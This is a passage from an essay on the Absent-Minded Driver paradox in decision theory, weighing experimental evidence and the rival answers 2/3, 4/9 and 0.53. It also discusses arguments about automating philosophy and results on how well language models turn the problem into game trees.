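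That second explanation fails for payoffs of 20, 50 and 30, where the best plan is to continue 75% of the time. On average, the students planned to continue only 61% to 64% of the time, so by Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation they should have continued more often than planned once they were on the road. Instead, they continued 42% to 58% of the time. This is better evidence for the pull that Piccione and Rubinstein described.

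### Why behaviour does not decide between the answers

Levati and colleagues conclude that absentminded people who cannot commit themselves are prone to time inconsistency. Everyone in the dispute can accept this, whether they think changing the plan is a predictable mistake or a sensible revision.

The plans were not a reliable standard either. With payoffs of 30, 50 and 10, the best plan is to continue 25% of the time. The students planned to continue 37% to 45% of the time, but on the road they chose 28% to 31%, which is closer to the best plan.

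The rules of the experiment also settled matters that the story leaves open. In the second stage, each urn applied to only one exit, so a student controlled only the present turn. To test the view that a new rule carries over to the next intersection, experimenters would have to use the first urn again at the second exit without the student noticing.

Deck and Sarangi's experiment and the one in Jena can't test the answer of 0.53, for a different reason. In both, participants saw every map twice, even if they had taken the first exit. Every policy therefore led to the same number of visits, so the average payoff per visit equaled the average per trip, and 2/3 was the best policy by either measure with the driver's payoffs.

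## The case for calling two-thirds the correct answer to a philosophical question

### Who calls it correct

Experiments show how people choose, so anyone who calls 2/3 the right answer has to argue for it on other grounds. Yudkowsky makes the claim most plainly in his Arbital entry on the driver, where he writes, "The correct answer is 2/3." Wei Dai implies something similar in a 2009 post that asks why professional decision theorists failed to reach the solution on which his forum had "more or less converged". He means updateless decision theory or its close relative, timeless decision theory, and such a theory recommends 2/3 here.

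*The Absent-Minded Driver*, a 2010 post on the blog *The Big Questions*, rejects one of the rival answers. If its driver, Albert, adopts a policy of continuing with probability 1/3, he will not want to revise it at an intersection. The post calls this "clearly the wrong strategy" because it gets him home on only 2/9 of his trips, while tossing a fair coin at each exit would get him home on 1/4 of them. If getting home is all that counts, Albert's policy corresponds to 4/9 in the original problem.

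None of these writers cites the driver as evidence that philosophical questions in general have determinate answers. Yudkowsky believes something close to that, but he argues for it in a separate entry, where his main example is free will. The general claim needs its own argument, because one puzzle that philosophers discuss may have a right answer for reasons that don't apply to the rest.

Even in the driver's case, whether 2/3 is correct depends on which question it is supposed to answer. In the summary of his entry, Yudkowsky asks which probability maximises expected utility, given that the driver "has to implement the same policy at both intersections". All parties agree that the answer to this question is 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein derived it, and Milano and Perea accept it for a driver who must choose in the bar. In the body of the entry, Yudkowsky instead asks with what probability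 the driver should continue at "a generic-looking intersection" to maximise expected utility. Writers dispute the answer to this second question because they disagree about which expected utility a driver at an intersection should calculate.

### What the disputants share

The case for a single right answer begins with what all sides accept: the road, the payoffs and the driver's forgetfulness. They also agree that a driver who continues with probability p at each intersection averages 4p − 3p² per trip, and that no policy beats the 4/3 he gets from p = 2/3. A sceptic could check this by simulating a million trips. Few philosophical disputes can be checked in a similar way; simulation can't show whether free will is compatible with determinism, for example.

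Judging a policy by its expected payoff per trip also fits the story, because the driver makes one trip, receives one payoff, and wants that payoff to be as high as possible.

Yudkowsky also argues from simplicity. A driver who accepts 2/3 because it is the best policy can use the same calculation in the bar and on the road, while the other approaches require a further calculation that may give a different answer. Yudkowsky grants that simplicity is only one virtue of a theory of practical rationality, so the argument is modest. It would fail if the simpler theory left out something the driver needs.

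On the forum where Wei Dai posted, the topic page *absent minded driver* describes the case as "a problem for testing decision theories". To test a theory against a case, one must already know what the theory should recommend. Yudkowsky seems to use 2/3 in this way. He says that the academic literature considers it nice to arrive at 2/3, "but this is not mandatory", and he evidently thinks it should be. But Milano and Perea know that their answer of 0.53 differs from almost every other paper's, and they defend it with arguments about updating and betting. A defender of 2/3 cannot refute them by saying that they failed the test. He has to argue that the average per trip is the right standard, and his claim that 2/3 is correct then depends on that argument.

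### What formalising forced people to decide

Telling the driver to do whatever is best, given his beliefs, does not give him enough information to calculate anything. To turn the advice into a formula, a theorist must choose whether the possibilities are whole trips or states that specify both a trip and a time. The theorist must also decide how much the present choice controls, what credence the driver should have, and which quantity the driver should maximise.

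Suppose the theorist gives the driver thirder credence and wants the average payoff at an intersection. The calculation then involves three probabilities of continuing:

- p is the probability that he continues now.
- s is the probability that he continues at Y later, if he is now at X.
- r is the probability with which he continues at X, which determines how likely he is to have reached Y already.

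His expected payoff is

[p(4 − 3s) + r(4 − 3p)]/(1 + r).

The driver reasons the same way wherever he is, so r, s and p must end up equal. Theorists get different answers because they disagree about which of r and s should change with p while the driver looks for the best p, and which he should hold fixed and set equal to p afterwards.

| What changes along with p | Chance of continuing |
|---|---|
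| Nothing else | 2/3 |
| The later turn, s | 4/9 |
| The earlier turn, r | About 0.72 |
| Both r and s | About 0.53 |

Aumann, Hart and Perry get the first figure, Piccione and Rubinstein the second, and Milano and Perea the last. The 0.72, which solves 3p² + 9p = 8, would be the answer for a driver who treats his choice as evidence of what he did earlier but not of what he will do later. It is hard to see why anyone would reason like that, so the row is included only for completeness.

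The answer can also depend on which quantity the driver maximises. If he lets r and s both change along with p, he arrives at 2/3 by maximising his average payoff per trip instead of per intersection.

In 1997, the puzzle was that two arguments both sounded right but gave different answers. The formula now shows which variable the arguments treat differently, which is real progress. But the mathematics is equally valid in every row of the table, so choosing between the rows requires another kind of argument.

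Formalising also made some errors easy to settle. For example, a theorem refutes Schwarz's draft claim that some payoffs leave Aumann, Hart and Perry's test without a solution, so nobody has to consult intuitions about it. There is no comparable proof that a driver must hold s fixed, or that he must not.

A dispute under Wei Dai's post shows how an incomplete description of a problem can lead to what looks like a disagreement about rationality. The commenters were discussing a driver who has some evidence about where he is. One called Wei Dai's solution "unambiguously correct" and accused a critic of solving a different problem. The critic replied that he hadn't changed the problem and that Wei Dai had represented it wrongly. They disagreed about whether the evidence at the two exits is independent.

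Suppose a signal tells the driver which exit he is at and is right three times in four. He continues when it indicates the first exit and exits when it indicates the second. If, on each trip, the signal is either right at both exits or wrong at both, his average payoff is 3. If its errors at the two exits are independent, his average is about 2.44. The signal's accuracy alone therefore does not determine his average payoff.

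### What the agreement is worth

Several frameworks recommend 2/3, and their agreement may seem to provide independent support for that answer. Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, that if very different approaches to philosophy arrive at similar answers, that is evidence that they are tracking the truth. If they agree on only some subjects, one could trust them on those.

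The arguments for 2/3 are more alike than they look. The planner in the bar, the updateless agent, Halpern's driver who is sure he is at X, and the evidential halfer all maximise 4p − 3p². Aumann, Hart and Perry; Gilboa; and Battigalli in effect all use a second test, which depends on the slope of the same expression.

The two methods would therefore still agree after most changes to the payoffs. Whenever home is worth more than the motel, the slope of the planning payoff falls steadily as p rises. If the driver also has a coin, exactly one rule passes Aumann, Hart and Perry's test, and it is always the planning-optimal rule. Matching readings from two thermometers support each other because the readings could have differed. The two methods cannot give different results under these conditions, so their agreement does not provide that kind of support.

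That makes the agreement weak evidence that 2/3 is rational, but it still helps a driver who cannot decide between causal thirding and evidential halfing, because he can continue with probability 2/3 under either. It does not help if he is also considering the other pairings of credence and decision theory, which do not give 2/3.

People who agree about this case for different reasons may disagree about another. Aumann, Hart and Perry, for example, disagree with the planner when the driver loses his coin.

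Yudkowsky does not treat Aumann, Hart and Perry's result as a second proof of his own. Once their driver expects to use 2/3, he is indifferent between policies, so he needs a further principle to settle on 2/3. That principle is to look for a policy that makes all policies look equally good and then adopt it. Yudkowsky reports that this is "allegedly" a general rule for such problems, so he accepts their number but is plainly unimpressed by how they get it.

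### Has the hard part been assumed?

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they try to answer confusing questions without an established method. He contrasts it with mathematics, where a proof can end a debate. A commenter on the essay suggests that a problem moves from philosophy into mathematics once people agree on a description of the problem and a set of axioms.

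By that test, finding the p that maximises 4p − 3p² is not a philosophical question, and we should expect it to have one answer. A student can easily find it by differentiating the expression. The hard part is showing that a driver who has reached an intersection, and may already be at Y, should still maximise the same expression.

If philosophy includes only questions that lack a method, however, then by definition no philosophical question can have a calculable answer, and the driver's problem could not count for or against the claim. It is fairer to ask how good the argument for the standard is.

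The argument against 0.53, which comes from counting some trips twice, seems strong. No theorem establishes that the driver should care about his average per trip rather than his average per intersection. The philosophical reasoning favours two-thirds because of what the driver wants in the story and because it would be foolish to count the same trip twice.

This argument is less effective against causal decision theorists and defenders of 4/9, who deny that the driver is choosing a policy for the whole trip. Neither group has confused two averages. Answering them requires saying what a person is choosing when he knows that he will reason, or has already reasoned, in exactly the same way elsewhere. The payoffs do not determine this.

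When commenters on Wei Dai's 2009 post pointed out the double counting, Yudkowsky praised them as though they had solved the problem. Wei Dai had wanted something harder from the start, a general decision algorithm that also made sense as an account of belief, and he objected that spotting errors in Piccione and Rubinstein's reasoning was not really the problem. In 2016 Yudkowsky added a note to his comment conceding that Wei Dai was correct and that he himself had misunderstood the point.

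Wei Dai's task has two parts, one about decisions and one about beliefs. An algorithm that "makes the right decisions" has to get 2/3 in this case, but getting it in one case is little evidence that the algorithm is right in general. The updateless calculation doesn't settle the driver's credence α, and the answer 2/3 is compatible with an α of either 3/5 or 2/3, depending on the decision theory paired with it.

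### Executable philosophy

Yudkowsky sets out his general view in Arbital's *Executable philosophy*, his term for philosophical work that people can apply to designing machine intelligence. He wants such work to use terms precise enough for a program and to reach adequate answers within years or decades, not centuries. His example of failure is a twenty-page paper that explains the "goodness" of a chess move by saying which moves are "better" than others, which brings its author no closer to writing a program that plays chess.

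Wei Dai's world program for the driver meets this standard, but so do its rivals. Each row of the table above needs only a few lines of code. For 4/9, a program could keep recalculating the best plan until the number stops changing. Yudkowsky's discipline is good for exposing proposals that nobody could calculate with, but the leading answers to the driver's problem can be calculated.

The same point counts against one of his explanations for why philosophical disputes last so long. He thinks that academic incentives favour continued dispute, because an open question keeps everyone publishing, and that many philosophers have never learned to check whether their concepts are precise enough to program. Milano and Perea state their answer to the driver's problem as exactly as anyone in the dispute, so vagueness cannot be what keeps this disagreement going, even though a journal article with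 a new answer 27 years after the symposium may look like an example of what he describes.

Yudkowsky also recommends replacing a confusing question with the question of which process in people's minds produces the confusion. He argues that this second question is guaranteed to have an answer even if the original is incoherent, because some process must be running. As a check, he suggests asking whether one could write a program that would be confused in the same way.

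One could probably write a program that is a fair model of someone puzzling over the driver's paradox. It would use its current plan to estimate where the driver is, choose the best plan for the rest of the trip, and then repeat the process because its estimate assumed the old plan. Starting from 2/3, it would switch to 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12. If left to run, however, it would settle at 4/9, an answer that Yudkowsky rejects, so explaining why someone wavers does not establish which answer is correct.

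His other proposal is to recast philosophical issues as questions about how to design an artificial intelligence. Someone designing a forgetful driving program would choose its policy before any trip and aim for the best average payoff over trips, and so would choose 2/3. That is good advice for a designer, but a designer is always in the position of the driver in the bar, so anyone who recasts the question this way assumes that the bar is the right standpoint.

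Yudkowsky himself warns against this kind of mistake, telling readers to check whether a solution has "merely chopped off all the interesting parts of the problem". An updateless theorist could reply that nothing is missing, because a driver on the road can do the designer's calculation too. Wei Dai named the best candidate for a missing part, an account of what the driver should believe about where he is.

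A reader of the entry asked what was wrong with the conventional method of defining terms clearly and weighing the arguments for each position. The history of the driver's problem supports that method. Economists used it to define absentmindedness and to distinguish planning-optimal from action-optimal rules, and Wei Dai relied on both the definition and the distinction when he wrote about the case.

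### Whether philosophy has a method that a machine could follow

Wei Dai has general doubts about automating philosophy. In a 2023 comment, he wrote that people understand the epistemology of science much better than that of philosophy, and that science and philosophy seem to advance by different methods. He is therefore suspicious of the assumption that the same AI techniques will work equally well for both.

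*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a forum post of April 2026, contrasts this with the view of Williamson, a philosopher and former Wykeham Professor of Logic. Williamson holds that philosophy is a science in the same sense as mathematics, and that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. He also thinks it advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers and does not depend on isolated visionaries. If that is right, AI systems that can automate the natural and formal sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. The post presents this argument to get it into circulation, but concludes that Wei Dai is more likely to be right.

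Much of the work on the driver problem fits Williamson's description, and its theorems alone might be mistaken for a minor branch of mathematics. Isbell relaxed a definition in 1957, Piccione and Rubinstein found a paradox in the result forty years later, and others then proved how the candidate solutions are related. These researchers corrected one another's mistakes and used counterexamples to show where a principle fails.

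The unresolved part fits Wei Dai's description better. A reply under the 2026 post points out that mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from evidence that starts by giving higher probability to hypotheses that shorter programs can express. These formal accounts are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them.

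Expected-utility theory does not seem to be such an account, even for questions about rational choice, because its usual version, Savage's, does not apply to the driver's problem as it stands. Another commenter explains that this sort of thing happens in philosophy because philosophers have to examine the categories they reason with, whereas a geometer can define points and lines and move on. Decision theorists normally take for granted what a state and an act are, but the driver's problem forces them to examine both.

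A third commenter suggests that people easily get stuck on wrong answers in philosophy when hypothetical cases are difficult to test, and is baffled by someone who admits that people who take only one box in Newcomb's problem leave with more money, yet still argues for taking both. Someone else replies that the problem practically states this fact, so people who take both boxes have already considered it. Similarly, Piccione and Rubinstein knew when they derived 4/9 that its average payoff per trip is lower than that of 2/3. Claims about average payoffs can be tested, but none of the parties has made a false one.

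This also creates a difficulty for a plan that Bentham's Bulldog credits to Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would then trust whichever system did best on questions with checkable answers to answer philosophical ones. But halfers and thirders can agree on every checkable fact about the driver, including how often he visits each intersection and what he earns. When he can use a coin, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer even choose the same policy. A test scored by the driver's payoffs would rank them equally, although they disagree about α.

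The plan might still work if success in physics or forecasting came with good judgment about cases like this. Bentham's Bulldog allows that it might not, and gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know that thirding is the right answer in Sleeping Beauty. If that is something he or she knows, the knowledge must come from an argument other than the driver's best policy, because halfers can explain that policy too.

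Wei Dai hopes to work at a more general level. He observes in the 2019 essay that people use philosophy to solve decision theory rather than individual decision problems. A commenter imagines a community going further and, after solving many philosophical problems, noticing "generators", recipes that turn a new problem into a standard form and then solve that form. The updateless recipe is a natural candidate, since it gives an answer for the driver with or without a coin. But whoever writes the world program must first decide what the payoff line measures and which choices belong to a single function, so much of the philosophical work comes before anyone applies the recipe.

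Wei Dai also compares philosophy to a machine that can go back and revise its output. The machine may already have printed the right answer, but an observer cannot tell whether that answer will change again. Most writers since 1997 have given 2/3, and they may well be right, but the calculation does not show that the debate over what the driver should do on the road is finished.

### Language models and the driver's tree

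Turning a verbal description of the problem into a game tree is mechanical enough to test on language models. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) asked three OpenAI models to translate descriptions of games into trees that software can read. The driver's problem was one of 18 games in their own test set. Each model made five attempts per game under each condition, and they checked by hand whether the tree, the information sets and the payoffs matched the description.

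The models had to write the file directly in the basic condition. In the others, they had worked examples to follow and wrote code for a game-theory program. Some conditions also returned error messages so that the model could correct its code, or added a separate first step in which the model identified the decision points a player cannot tell apart. The table gives the number of correct trees, out of five, for the driver problem.

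| Help given | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worked examples | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Worked examples and error messages | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Worked examples and the information-set step | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All of these | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The size of the tree was not the obstacle. A market-entry game in the same set also has two decision points and three endings, but its players always know where they are. GPT-4 and GPT-4o got that game right all five times with only the worked examples. With every kind of help, GPT-4o was right all five times on a three-player game with 22 decision points, but only twice on the driver. It may have had particular trouble with an information set that contains two points on the same path, though five attempts at one game are too few to be sure. All three models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current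 models can do.

Deng and colleagues built their system so that software could compute equilibria from the finished tree. That step is well defined for most games, but for the driver someone must first specify what to search for. The same correct tree can give three different answers. If the software searches lotteries over his two pure strategies, the best plan is always to continue, for a payoff of 1. If it searches behavioural strategies for the highest payoff per trip, he should continue with probability 2/3. If it searches for a plan that survives a full review at each intersection, that probability is 4/9.
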